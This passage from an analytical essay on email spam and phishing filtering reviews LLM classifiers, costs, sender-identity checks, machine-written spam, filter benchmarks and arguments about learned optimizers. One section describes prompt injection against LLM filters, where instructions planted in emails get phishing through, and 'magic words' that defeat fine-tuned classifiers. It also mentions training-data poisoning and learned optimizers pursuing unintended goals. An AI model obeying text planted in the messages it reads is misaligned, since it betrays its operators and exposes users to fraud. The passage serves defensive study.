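| Grok-3 | 88% | 24.1% | 43.3% |

An accuracy of 95% from a one-paragraph instruction is impressive, given that Graham needed thousands of sorted messages before his filter could do anything. But the false positive rate is far too high for a filter that acts on its own. Even at 2.4%, the best rate in the table, a filter would lose about one message a day for someone who receives 40 legitimate ones. Hotmail, which delivered 600 million messages a day in 2007, would have lost more than 14 million a day. The samples are small, since 2.4% of 170 is four messages, but the other rates are so high that this hardly changes the conclusion.

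When phishing and harmless emails were translated, the models still caught nearly all the phishing but flagged many more of the harmless messages. This suggests that the models don't work equally well in every language, though some of the extra false alarms may come from the translations, which can make ordinary mail read oddly.

The wording of the instruction also changed the results. Hasan and colleagues tested several versions on 180 legitimate and 20 phishing emails. One listed five warning signs, such as an urgent tone and suspicious links, and another only asked for a verdict. With the list, the models caught 95% of the phishing on average, compared with 82% without it. But only 54% of the messages they flagged were phishing, down from 77%, so adding the list had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging an email.

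Bad instructions can do much more harm. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email agents built on leading models could fail more than 97% of the time when researchers searched for the worst valid configuration. By comparison, it reports that about 9% to 20% of people fall for simulated phishing. The 97% figure is therefore not typical, but a provider would have to test any change to the instruction as carefully as a new filter.

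Newer models still produce false positives. Malik and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Llama 4 Maverick and Jev, a model that returns only a decision and a confidence value, on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing. The models caught 92% to 98% of the phishing emails, but only 65% to 71% of the messages they flagged were phishing. Even Jev, which did best, flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails.

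However, this barely tested the models' understanding, because they saw the sender's address, the subject line and a few facts such as the email's length and number of spelling mistakes, but not the text itself. Nobody has documented how the labels were assigned.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) provides a better test of a recent model. Its dataset contains 3,300 real emails and six variations of each written by a language model, 23,100 in total. Models had to sort these into phishing, spam and legitimate mail. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the subject and text, it mistook 33 phishing emails for legitimate mail and flagged 398 legitimate emails as phishing. When it was also given the sender, links and attachment names, these numbers fell to 13 and 215. If about a third of the collection was legitimate, 215 is roughly 3% of the legitimate emails.

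Gemini classified one email and all six of its variations as legitimate, although the original was labeled as phishing in the public collection it came from. The researchers investigated and found that Gemini was right, because the email was a genuine inquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

Gemini identified only 29% of non-phishing spam from the text alone, and 25% when it also saw the sender and links. It classified most of the rest as legitimate.

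The test made this task harder than it would be in practice, because the variations had clean text and could use the domains of real companies, which removed much of the usual evidence of spam. A more basic difficulty is that a shop's weekly offer has the same purpose whether or not the recipient signed up for it, whereas phishing has a dishonest purpose that a reader can recognise. Even a model that understands every word of the offer therefore needs recipients' reports to tell whether it is spam.

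### What it costs to read everything

The three language models that Malik and colleagues tested cost between $0.03 and $0.10 per 1,000 messages and took a little over a second per message. Jev cost about $0.015 per 1,000 messages and took 0.6 seconds per message. Reading the four billion messages that Hotmail processed each day in 2007 would cost about $130,000 a day, or $47 million a year, at Gemini's price, and about $148 million a year at Llama 4 Maverick's.

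Full emails would cost more to process than the short summaries in this test, but a large provider would run its own models instead of paying the public price. Google or Microsoft could probably afford to have a small language model read every email, but a provider that can reject most spam based on the sender's record has little reason to pay for it.

At those prices, reading a million messages with a language model costs between $15 and $102. On the forum for spammers, the price of sending a million was between about $3 and $500. A provider that used a language model on all bulk spam might therefore spend as much on reading it as the spammer spent on sending it, though the comparison depends on the kind of spam.

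Personalised fraud is more expensive to produce. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one such email at $0.002 to $0.004, or $2,000 to $4,000 per million. A criminal who hopes to steal thousands of dollars from one victim can easily afford that, but it is 20 to 120 times the cost of having one of the three language models read the message.

One way to save money is to use a cheap filter for the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a language model. Malik and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. If 5% of messages were doubtful, the daily bill of $130,000 would fall to $6,500. False positives would fall too, because a model that wrongly flags 2.4% of the legitimate mail it reads would wrongly flag only about 0.12% of all legitimate mail.

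This arrangement works only if the first filter gives intermediate scores to the messages it is likely to misjudge. It gave the hive message a spam probability of .2, so if the provider passed on only messages with scores between .3 and .9, that message would never reach the language model. A wider range would include it, but also a great deal of ordinary mail.

### Looking up the sender's claim

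*PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that instead checks the sender's claimed identity, because even a perfectly written phishing email can contain a claim about who sent it. The program does this in four steps.

1. It draws the email as the recipient would see it and reads the text from the result, so invisible characters have no effect.
2. A fairly small neural network marks the words that say who the sender is and the words that ask the reader to do something.
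3. The program looks up the claimed sender in a list of 3,650 organisations and their 4,536 email domains. It can match misspelled names, and it compares the domain of anyone who claims to be a colleague with the recipient's own.
4. It raises an alarm if the email asks for some action and comes from a domain that doesn't belong to the claimed sender.

A language model helps build the list. When the program encounters an unfamiliar organisation, an agent searches the web for its official site and collects the email addresses there. The search takes about seven minutes, but it runs in the background and only once per organisation, while the part that classifies each message stays small and fast.

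Liu and colleagues compared the program with a detector that prompts GPT-4 to look for signs of phishing, and with SpamAssassin in its default configuration. They also created 14,672 phishing emails, each written by a language model to target one of 681 real researchers, but never sent them to the researchers.

| | PiMRef | GPT-4 with a prompt | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail flagged | 1.2% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
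| Phishing from 2015–2023 caught | 91.2% | 36.6% | 2.5% |
| Phishing from 2023–2024 caught | 93.1% | 100% | 8.1% |
| Personalised phishing caught | 86.4% | 76.0% | 0.15% |
| Seconds per message | 0.04 | 5.66 | 1.32 |

They then ran the programs on 9,369 emails in three volunteers' mailboxes, including 87 simulated phishing emails and 6 real ones that the volunteers reported. About 90% of PiMRef's alarms were correct, so it raised roughly ten false alarms. Only 7% of GPT-4's alarms were correct, so it must have raised more than a thousand false ones. The university's own filter caught 3 of the 87 simulated emails.

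One of GPT-4's mistakes shows why reading an email carefully may not be enough. The email claimed to come from a conference on human-robot interaction, and its address ended in humanrobot.com. GPT-4 could mistake that for the real address because it looks plausible, but the real one ends in humanrobotinteraction.org, which nobody could work out from the email. A newer model could find the real address by searching the web, but a search for every message would make the filter even slower and more expensive.

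In the mail they labelled themselves, Liu and colleagues counted a message as phishing only if it impersonated somebody and asked for an action. This favoured PiMRef, which looks for exactly those two things. They also compared it with GPT-4, which was an old model by 2025. But the gap in false alarms is so large that it probably doesn't depend on these choices.

PiMRef makes mistakes that a filter that understands the message might avoid. The hive message mentions "the county" without naming one, so the program may find no organisation to look up. If the message did name the county, the program would probably flag it, but it would also flag a genuine notice from the county's contractor. Liu and colleagues found false alarms of this type, including one for a newsletter that a mailing company had sent on behalf of the American tax authority. The program also can't stop the invoice fraud from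 a hacked supplier's account, because the sender's name and domain match.

### Spam that language models write

Spammers use language models too. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that language models wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. Barracuda, a security company, and its academic partners ran a detector for machine-written text on the company's collection of malicious mail from 2022 to 2025. To measure how often the detector was wrong, they assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A version of the article on Smarter MSP reports that, with the same detector, the share was only 14% for emails that try to trick a company into making a payment.

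These figures show who writes spam but don't measure how much of it reaches the inbox. According to the article, the more formal style and better grammar "likely" help malicious emails evade filters, but this is a guess. Columbia Engineering, whose researchers worked on the study, reports that attackers mainly used the models to fix typing and grammar mistakes and did not change their strategies. If so, a filter loses some evidence from bad spelling but can still use the link, the sender and the request.

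Several laboratory tests suggest that the new wording does make phishing harder to detect. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on human-written and machine-written messages. Nine of the ten did worse on the machine-written messages. The detector that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

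The two sets of messages came from different sources, so Chen and colleagues caution that authorship may not explain the whole difference. They also ran two controlled tests. In one, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, and the method of rewriting changed how many the detectors caught. In the other, they changed only the language model that wrote the messages. One detector caught 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, and another caught 87.8% of it. A provider therefore can't test its filter on one model's writing and assume the filter will handle writing from other models.

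Language models also have some trouble with rewritten phishing. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in professional business language. GPT-4o then missed 8 of the rewrites and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24, although both had caught almost all of the originals. Grok-3 missed none, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of legitimate English mail.

But old methods can sometimes catch machine-written phishing. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained conventional classifiers on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and legitimate mail from Enron, then tested them on 88 phishing emails written by GPT-4o and Llama 3. The best combinations caught all 88, and the worst caught 47%.

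On a large set of later mail, their best classifier was right 94% of the time, but even a filter that blocked nothing would have been right 83% of the time.

The contrast with SpamAssassin's 0.15% in the PiMRef test probably comes from the content of the emails. Kulal and colleagues asked for messages that impersonated well-known American brands and contained misleading links, as ordinary phishing has for twenty years. The emails in the PiMRef test were invitations to conferences and internships that matched each researcher's interests. A classifier trained on demands to verify a bank account has little basis for flagging such invitations, whoever writes them.

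Experiments on people also suggest that attackers gain most from personalisation. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an automatic system looked up 7,700 participants on the web and wrote an email for each. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing emails, whether a person or a language model had written the generic ones.

Personalised text makes it harder for a provider to group the copies of a mailing or learn its typical words. It doesn't give the spammer a new domain or sending machine for each victim, so sender reputation still applies. The laboratory tests mostly leave out evidence about the sender, so they can't show that machine-written spam gets past Gmail or Outlook more often.

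### Messages that give the filter orders

A prompted language model receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in the email that looks like an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Earlier filters were not vulnerable to it because they could not follow instructions in an email. Graham's filter, for example, could only assign the word "ignore" a probability. The weakness comes from the same ability that lets an operator set up the filter with a sentence of plain English.

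Hasan and colleagues added several kinds of false instruction to the 189 rewritten phishing emails. Between 1% and 3% of the resulting messages got through, depending on the model. When they added one direct instruction to 1,000 ordinary phishing emails, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Grok-3 12.3%. Some of these emails might have got through without the instruction, so its true effect may be smaller. The paper's results for injection and rewriting never exceed 13%, but its conclusion gives attack success rates of 10% to 40%.

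A language model's resistance to prompt injection depends a lot on how its developer trained it. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that injection almost never worked on GPT-4o as a spam classifier but often worked on Llama-3-70B. They attributed GPT-4o's resistance to training that ranks the operator's instructions above other text.

Providers have other defences too. Legitimate mail rarely tells a spam filter what to decide, so text that does is good evidence of spam, just as an ordinary letter written as a character code is. An article about computer security might quote such an instruction, but the filter can weigh it against the rest of the message. The provider can also limit the model to returning a label, so that a successful injection does no more harm than any other missed spam. The filter can still use the sending domain's record, which the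 text of an email can't change.

Well-chosen words can get spam past a fine-tuned classifier that outputs a score, even though the classifier has no written instruction for an email to override. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* identified 11 "magic words" for the Enron collection. When the researchers put such words or sentences at the start of spam messages, the fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models let every message through. The effect weakened when the words came later in the message.

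This is the good word attack again, against models with far more knowledge of language than the filters of 2005. Retraining on messages that contain the magic words would probably make the attack less effective, as it did for Lowd and Meek, at least until spammers found new words.

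## Did defenders keep up, and which layer did the work?

Most of the tests described so far tried one filtering method against one trick. Email users notice only the combined result, which is how much spam reaches the inbox and how much real mail goes missing. For anyone with one of the better filters, that result has been good against ordinary bulk spam for at least ten years. Which method contributed most is harder to determine, because a message usually has to pass several of them to reach the inbox.

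### The share of mail that is spam

According to figures that Wang and colleagues cite, spam once made up as much as 90% of all email, and in 2012 its share fell to the lowest level in five years. Kaspersky (2026) puts spam's share at 44.99% for 2025. That is about 0.8 spam messages for every legitimate one, compared with nine for every legitimate one when the share was 90%.

The fall in spam's share of email doesn't show that filters improved, because the share depends on how much spam and other mail people send. Spammers who get through less often may send more, as Microsoft's John Scarrow saw in 2007. And if every online shop starts sending three notices per parcel, spam's share falls even if spammers send as much as before.

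The spam share also depends on where someone counts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Email Spam Detection Through Network Characteristics*, by Ouyang, Ray and colleagues, covers mail arriving at a research institute during one week of each month from May 2009 to April 2011. In the first of those weeks, the institute's blocklists refused about 165,000 delivery attempts. Of the messages that got past the blocklists and that the researchers could classify, about 30,000 were spam and 18,000 were legitimate. Spam was 63% of this classified mail, or 92% of the total if every refused attempt counts as one spam message.

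### Blocking rates

Google claims in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. These figures imply that up to about 14 million spam messages a day get through.

To calculate such a rate, Google has to know how much spam it missed, which it presumably learns largely from user reports. If it counted only reported spam, and users reported one missed message in ten, a measured rate of 99.9% would really be about 99%. Google also gave no false positive rate with the claim. In the RETVec experiment, the improved Gmail classifier still missed about 0.8% of spam, eight times the 0.1% implied by a rate of 99.9%. Either Gmail's other defences catch most of what that classifier misses, or Google counted differently in the two cases.

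Independent tests avoid some of these problems. Virus Bulletin, which certifies security products, sends the same live mail to every product at the same time. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, report on a test with 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones, sent over 16 days in May 2026. The table shows the results for five of the eleven products.

| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
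|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 99.988% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Bitdefender | 99.982% | 99.94% | 0 |
| Zoho Mail | 99.385% | 99.52% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 94.14% | 2 |
| Rspamd, open-source version | 68.013% | 54.81% | 39 |

The other six each caught at least 99.89% of the spam and blocked no legitimate mail. But these are only the results that vendors agreed to publish. Half of the products tested that quarter took part privately, and a vendor that expects a bad result has a reason to choose that option.

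As with Graham's early results, the sample of legitimate mail is too small for a result of no false positives to be strong evidence. A filter that marks one legitimate message in 400 as spam would still have no false positives in about 5% of such tests. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 0.38% for Coro, one of the six, in the test published that December. Coro had no false positives in May 2026, which could be due to improvement or luck.

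The test does penalise blocking legitimate mail heavily. Its final score is the percentage of spam caught minus five times the percentage of legitimate mail blocked, with newsletters counting for less. Because the test has far fewer legitimate messages than spams, blocking one legitimate message lowers the score as much as missing about 410 spams. That number is the test's value of λ from the first section, and it lies between the two stricter values that Androutsopoulos and colleagues tried.

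The best evidence that good filters kept up is how little their results have changed. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* gives Bitdefender a catch rate of 99.99% with no false positives, and its results ten years later were practically the same. Spammers could buy the product and test against it throughout that decade, but they made no lasting progress in this kind of test. Filters did have setbacks. In November 2012, Virus Bulletin (2012) reported that many products were catching more spam again after declines earlier that year, but that they lagged on phishing.

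However, this is mostly a test of bulk spam. Project Honey Pot, which collects spam with trap addresses, supplied the largest share of it in 2026. Trap addresses have no owners, so criminals don't send them fraud tailored to a particular person, such as a fake invoice. Trap mail is also easy to label. Cormack notes that people may disagree about how to classify as many as 3% of messages, so a catch rate of 99.98% is only meaningful for messages that nearly everyone would classify the same way.

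Microsoft (2026) used its customers' mail, which includes frauds aimed at real people, to measure what a second vendor's filter added to its own Defender. Over a year, the second filter raised the catch of malicious mail by an average of 0.29% and of spam by 0.68%. The gain for promotional mail was 15%. Microsoft was measuring its rivals, and mail that both filters missed would not appear as a gain for either. The contrast with promotional mail is still believable, because recipients differ in which promotions they want, and two vendors' filters can easily classify them differently.

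Microsoft also counts malicious messages removed from the inbox after delivery. Whether these did any harm depends on if the recipient opened them first, which no catch rate measures.

Money lost to fraud would be a better measure of harm than the number of messages. Suppose a company's filter blocks 9,999 spam messages in a year and misses one. The catch rate is 99.99% whether that one message advertised pills or persuaded the accountant to send £40,000 to a criminal. But loss figures are incomplete because some victims are too embarrassed to report a fraud and others never notice it. Losses also depend on whether the accountant phones the supplier to check the request and whether the bank can recover the money. Rising losses could therefore mean that filters are missing more fraud, that criminals are choosing richer victims, or that more people are reporting it.

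Defenders kept up with bulk spam, at least where someone paid for a good filter. The evidence is less clear on whether they kept up with fraud emails written for a single recipient.

### Which legitimate mail goes missing

In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam tested several free filters on 49,086 messages that one person had received between August 2003 and March 2004, and examined each legitimate message that was lost. About half of the legitimate mail was personal, but the better filters lost hardly any of it. Messages from strangers and advertising from companies the person dealt with were much more likely to be lost.

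A lost advertisement does little harm, but SpamAssassin's learning filter, running alone, lost 15 legitimate messages, and eight were receipts, itineraries, passwords or similar notices. Such notices made up only 4% of the recipient's legitimate mail. People usually notice when a password fails to arrive and look for it, but they are less likely to notice that an email from a stranger is missing.

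People also miss mail when they don't use a filter. The person had started using one in 2002, when spam was only a little over 20% of his mail, after overlooking two important messages that arrived among bursts of spam.

### Switching layers off

SpamAssassin helps show how much each layer contributed because its users can switch parts of it off. Its network tests look up outside information, such as whether a blocklist includes the sending machine or a domain in a link. In July 2009, Apache recorded how a new set of rules and scores compared with an older one, both with the network tests on and with them off. The learning filter was off in both cases.

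| | Older rules and scores | New rules and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Network tests off | 62.8% caught, 1.14% false positives | 79.8% caught, 0.91% false positives |
| Network tests on | 95.8% caught, 0.45% false positives | 99.5% caught, 0.44% false positives |

With the new rules, network tests cut missed spam from 20.2% to 0.5%. False positives also fell by half, so the improvement did not come just from blocking more mail. This strongly supports judging mail by its senders and links. The effect may be exaggerated, though, if the developers looked up the blocklists some days after the mail arrived, because the lists would then have included machines that were still unknown when the first copies went out.

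The value of network tests had apparently grown a great deal. SpamAssassin's *False Positive Rate*, a slide from 2002, gives a catch rate of 91% and a predicted rate of 93% to 95% with network tests on. Spammers had since learned to disguise their text, and the blocklists had probably improved. In August 2019, Apache recorded a catch rate of only 91.9% for rules and network tests together, down from the high rate of 2009, though false positives had also fallen, to 0.09%. The two collections of mail were different, so some of the decline in the catch rate may have nothing to do with spammers.

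Cormack and Lynam did the complementary experiment. They left network tests out altogether and compared SpamAssassin's rules with its learning filter.

| Configuration | Spam missed | Legitimate messages lost, of 9,038 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 9.49% | 17 |
| Learning filter only, user corrects mistakes | 2.10% | 15 |
| Both, user corrects mistakes | 1.51% | 6 |
| Both, no corrections | 7.49% | 6 |

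The learning filter did much better than the rules, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. Without the user's corrections, the same program missed five times as much spam, as the last two rows show. The experiment assumes that the user corrects every mistake immediately and accurately, which few people do, and it covers only one person's mail.

The rules also got worse over the eight months. They missed an estimated 7.7% of spam at the start and 11.4% by the end, while none of the learning filters showed a clear decline.

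The TREC spam track, a set of public trials that Cormack ran from 2005 to 2007, was the most extensive test of filters that used no outside information. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports on 53 filters and 318,482 messages. Each filter classified messages one at a time and received the correct answer after each. The best filter missed 1.78% of the spam in the public collection when set to lose 0.1% of legitimate mail, and 9.89% when set to lose 0.01%.

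The fair setting depends on what users will accept. After a conference on spam, a Microsoft blogger wrote in *Notes on the CEAS* that any component of a filter should block at most one legitimate message in 10,000. By that standard, the best content filter of 2005 let through about a tenth of spam, so a provider would have needed other defenses too. But the TREC filters could use message headers, so even this test did not measure filtering by wording alone.

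Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, found that the best and the median filter had both improved since the previous year. He concluded that spammers "have not defeated content-based filters".

He also tested what happens when the correct answers arrive late. Each filter learned whether a message was spam only after classifying about 1,000 more. Nine filters ran on four collections, and the delay made the results worse in 34 of the 36 cases. On the English public collection, the chance that one of the best filters scored a random spam message lower than a random legitimate one rose from about 1 in 1,850 to 1 in 600.

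### Hearn's estimate

In a mailing list discussion about encryption, Mike Hearn guessed that only a small percentage of Gmail's spam filtering relied on message content other than the domains in links. Another participant had suggested encrypting content but leaving sender information readable so that spam filters could still work. Hearn pointed out that filters also need the link domains, which are part of the content.

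Someone had once told him that Gmail's and Hotmail's filters differed by perhaps 1% in how much spam they covered. He thought a gap that small could determine whether people deleted five spam messages every day or never thought about spam.

Hearn worked on Gmail's defences for years, and his remark fits the research institute's records, where blocklists accounted for about 85% of the identified spam. But he offered it as a guess, and he had heard the 1% figure from someone else. He had spent much of his time on accounts and links, so he knew those defences best. His experience ended by 2014, long before Google put language models into Gmail. His account is decent evidence that records of senders and links did most of the blocking at one large provider in the early 2010s, but it can't support a precise percentage and doesn't apply to 2026.

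Even if he was right, content filtering could have been decisive for users. Someone who got 40 legitimate messages a day, and spam in the proportion that Hotmail reported in 2007, would be sent about 227 spam messages a day. A layer that caught only the last 1% would account for a tiny share of the spam blocked, but without it he would see about two spam messages every day.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

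SpamAssassin's 2009 results show how hard it is to divide credit between layers. Replacing the older rules with new ones and adding network tests raised the catch rate by 36.7 percentage points. If the network tests are added first, they contribute 33.0 points and the new rules 3.8. If the new rules are added first, they contribute 17.0 points and the network tests 19.7. Both divisions are correct. The layers overlap, so the one added second gets credit only for spam the first missed. Averaging the two orders, which is only a convention, gives the network tests about 26 points and the new rules about 10.

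SpamAssassin's list of tests accounts for the same overlap by giving each rule four default scores, one for each combination of the network tests and the learning filter being on or off. A rule worth two points on its own may be worth much less when a blocklist already catches most of the same messages. The filter therefore works better without a layer if the remaining scores are adjusted to compensate, and two researchers measuring that layer's contribution could get different answers depending on whether they adjusted them.

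The order of the layers also affects how effective each one appears. Ouyang and colleagues found that blocklists removed the most blatant senders and left subtler spam for the later layers. A later layer can have a low catch rate because it gets only the difficult cases. They also found that later layers could sometimes compensate for an earlier one that performed poorly. If removing a layer hardly changed a provider's overall catch rate, the layer might still have been useful, since another might have caught the spam it used to catch.

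One layer can also train another. In the last row of Cormack and Lynam's table, nobody corrected the learning filter, and SpamAssassin trained it on messages that its own human-written rules had classified with confidence. The filter missed an estimated 16% of spam at first, but only 2.7% by the end, when the rules alone were missing 11.4%. The learning filter accounted for that improvement over the rules, even though they supplied all its training labels.

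Filter layers at large providers also rely on one another. Gmail's sender scores, for example, draw on its content filter. In November 2025, Microsoft introduced a system of AI agents that grades messages people submit for review, so its staff have fewer to grade. If those grades are used to train an ordinary classifier that blocks a fraud a week later, one could credit the agents, the retraining or the person who submitted the first copy of the fraud.

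Spammers move towards whatever a provider guards least. Răileanu and Luca describe a message from the May 2026 test that threatened the owner of a Danish web domain with suspension. The scammer sent it through Jira, a program companies use to handle support requests, so it came from the ordinary mail system of Jira's owner, Atlassian, with a valid signature. Another message asked the reader to process a purchase order. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and probably came from a hijacked Microsoft 365 account. The text was short and businesslike, and the malicious link was inside an attached Word document.

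A filter that opened the document and followed the link inside could have caught the second message, and content analysis would have gotten the credit in a test. But the scammer probably hid the link and used someone else's account because filters already checked links and senders. Ordinary tests can't measure how much those checks deter spammers, because they include only spam that was sent.

### A year on live mail

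A large provider could settle much of this by running two filters on live mail for a year. One would be a general language model that gets no new training, instructions, examples or lists after the first day. The other would be a narrow classifier that the provider retrains every day. Each would run both with and without current records of senders and links, and the provider would randomly assign mailboxes to the four versions.

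The groups would have to be large. If only 1% of mailboxes had the frozen model, spammers would keep writing for the other 99%, and the experiment would measure ordinary drift instead of how well the model works against spammers trying to evade it. Giving each version a quarter of the mailboxes would make each one worth attacking, but it would also expose far more people to the spam that the worst version missed. The provider could reduce that risk by stopping any version that missed more spam than an agreed limit.

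People would also have to label random samples from both the inbox and the spam folder, since user reports alone would miss too much. To estimate a false positive rate of one in 10,000 to within about 20%, the provider would need about a million labelled legitimate messages for each version. Hotmail's volunteers labelled 100,000 messages a day in 2007, so this is feasible for a company of that size.

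The provider should count separately how many of the first thousand copies of each new mailing get through, and how many frauds written for a single person do, because obvious bulk spam would dominate an average catch rate. The case for needing a general model is strongest for these two kinds of mail. If the frozen model did as well in the twelfth month as in the first, while spammers were testing against it, there would be good evidence that general reasoning can replace retraining. If the retrained classifier with sender records matched it on new mailings and fell behind only on individual fraud, general reasoning would be necessary for a much smaller part of filtering.

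## Does hostile input force a narrow system to become general?

The designers of a spam filter choose its task but can't control what people send it. If spammers keep inventing messages that no existing rule covers, perhaps only a system that can work out what to do in unfamiliar situations will keep up. Several people made this argument long before language models could read mail.

### The "Spamularity"

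By 2004, spammers had begun to fool filters that judged single words by generating text with Markov chains, which choose each word according to the ones before it. *Spam Will Lead To Artificial Intelligence* (2004) predicted that filters would start to analyse grammar, that spammers would write better sentence generators, and that the economics of spam would keep both sides improving. Technology Liberation Front's *I Spambot* (2004) relayed a similar argument, that filters might one day become sophisticated enough to pass a Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart.

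In 2010 the novelist Charlie Stross thought that AI, if it was possible at all, was likely to emerge from the contest between spammers and their opponents, because spammers were writing software to pass as human correspondents and their opponents were writing software to detect it. He called this outcome the "Spamularity". In Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity*, the linguist Mark Liberman replied that the spam he received was not getting any harder to recognise. He suspected that spammers gained much more from sending more copies than from writing better ones. One of his readers added that people, not programs, were devising the improvements on both sides.

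Liberman's explanation fits the spam of that time, when botnets made extra copies very cheap. Spammers and email providers both eventually adopted language models, but mostly because researchers had developed them for other purposes. The contest gave both sides a reason to use general models, but there is little sign that it led to their development.

### Why varied tasks may favour search

A more careful version of the argument concerns machine learning in general. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by a standard represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights, but the model it produces usually isn't. An image classifier, for example, applies its weights without searching.

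But training might also produce a learned optimizer, a model that itself searches for options that score well by some internal standard. This is dangerous because that standard may differ from the one its developers intended. Suppose an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for red things, in which case it would navigate skilfully to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors.

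Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to increase the chance that training produces a learned optimizer, a model that itself searches for good answers. Such a model can find an answer for the situation it is in, so training doesn't have to find rules that work in every situation. The model can also respond to something new immediately, without waiting for training to correct it.

They illustrate this with a toy model. There are N situations, and each needs a completely different response. Training has a budget of P bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. It can spend f(x) bits on building a model that does x bits of searching by itself in every situation. It has to divide the rest among the N situations, so the total for each one is:

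(P − f(x)) / N + x

They assume that training will favour the x that makes this largest. To see how the result depends on N, suppose that P is 100 and that building x bits of search takes x² bits.

| Number of situations | Best amount of search | Total bits per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

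With one situation, search adds almost nothing. With 20, the best use of the entire budget is to build a model that searches.

There is some evidence that planning can develop without anyone building it in. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents that learned by trial and error to forage and survive in large, randomly generated worlds they could only partly see. Some of their behaviour looked like planning, although they had no planning component.

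The argument extends easily to an adversary. Each new trick a spammer invents adds to N, and spammers deliberately look for situations the filter isn't ready for.

### How well the argument fits a filter

Most spam does not fit the toy model's assumption that every situation needs a different response. The hive inspection message and its chimney version have different stories, but the filter should treat both the same way, and it has only three places to put a message. Spammers also tend to reuse old links, machines or wording in new mailings. The effective number of situations is therefore much smaller than the number of messages.

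Retraining also relaxes the toy model's assumption that one training budget must cover everything the system will ever meet. A provider that retrains every day has a new budget every day, and has to cover only the spam currently in circulation. If the 20 situations in the table arrived one per day, each could have the full 100 bits instead of 10. However, the filter isn't ready for a new situation until somebody has labelled an example and the provider has retrained.

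Hubinger and colleagues also identify conditions that discourage learned search, and spam filters meet several of them. Limited computing time favours answers worked out in advance during training, and a large provider has to judge billions of messages a day. A system that can save intermediate results has more scope for search, but a conventional text classifier scores each message separately and keeps nothing from one message to the next. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest keeping tasks narrow to avoid learned optimizers.

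Another of their conditions supports the opposite conclusion. People pursue goals, so a system that has to predict people may need a way to reason about goals, which it could reuse in its own searches. A filter that works out what a criminal wants an accountant to do is closer to such a system than one that counts the word "free".

Older filters never tested this possibility, because naive Bayes and logistic regression can only add up evidence and could not have become optimizers however varied their mail was. Their success shows that spam filtering did not need learned search for a long time, but it is little evidence of what a much larger model might learn from the same mail.

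### Adapting outside the filter

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to develop as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than necessarily as a single general agent. People learn and work with the same brain, but software can separate learning from work. Each released version of a service can stay fixed while a development process gathers experience from all the copies in use, trains a new version and tests it before release.

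This describes spam filtering well from the late 1990s until language models arrived. Between updates, the deployed text filter was a fixed scoring function. Gmail's sender scores changed continuously, but they were moving averages of past verdicts and reports. The people who chose what the filter should measure came up with the new ideas.

Drexler also explains why pooling experience is effective. If N copies of a system face similar tasks, and developers promptly correct each new error in all of them, each copy's chance of suffering from that error is at most 1/N. Perfect pooling would have exposed only one of the two million people on the hive spammer's list. A provider that blocks the message after it reaches 10,000 people still exposes only 0.5% of the list. But for a fraud written for one accountant, N is 1, so pooling offers no protection.

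PiMRef, the program that checks a sender's claimed identity, shows how this arrangement can work with newer technology. Its language-model agent does the slow work of adding to the list of known organisations, while the part that classifies incoming mail stays small.

The filter can stay narrow in such an arrangement, but the whole system may not. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in his theory plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". A set of services that can develop any new service is general, even if each service is narrow. At email providers, much of that generality came from employees, who could decide to check the contents of images or set up a team to deal with hijacked accounts.

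If AI agents take over this work, the system as a whole will contain general AI even if the filter doesn't. Attackers can also influence the development process by reporting mail dishonestly or poisoning the training data. An agent that reads reported messages may also encounter instructions that attackers wrote for it. Moving the adaptation outside the filter gives the provider time to test changes, but it doesn't keep hostile input out of development.

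### Two replies to the services view

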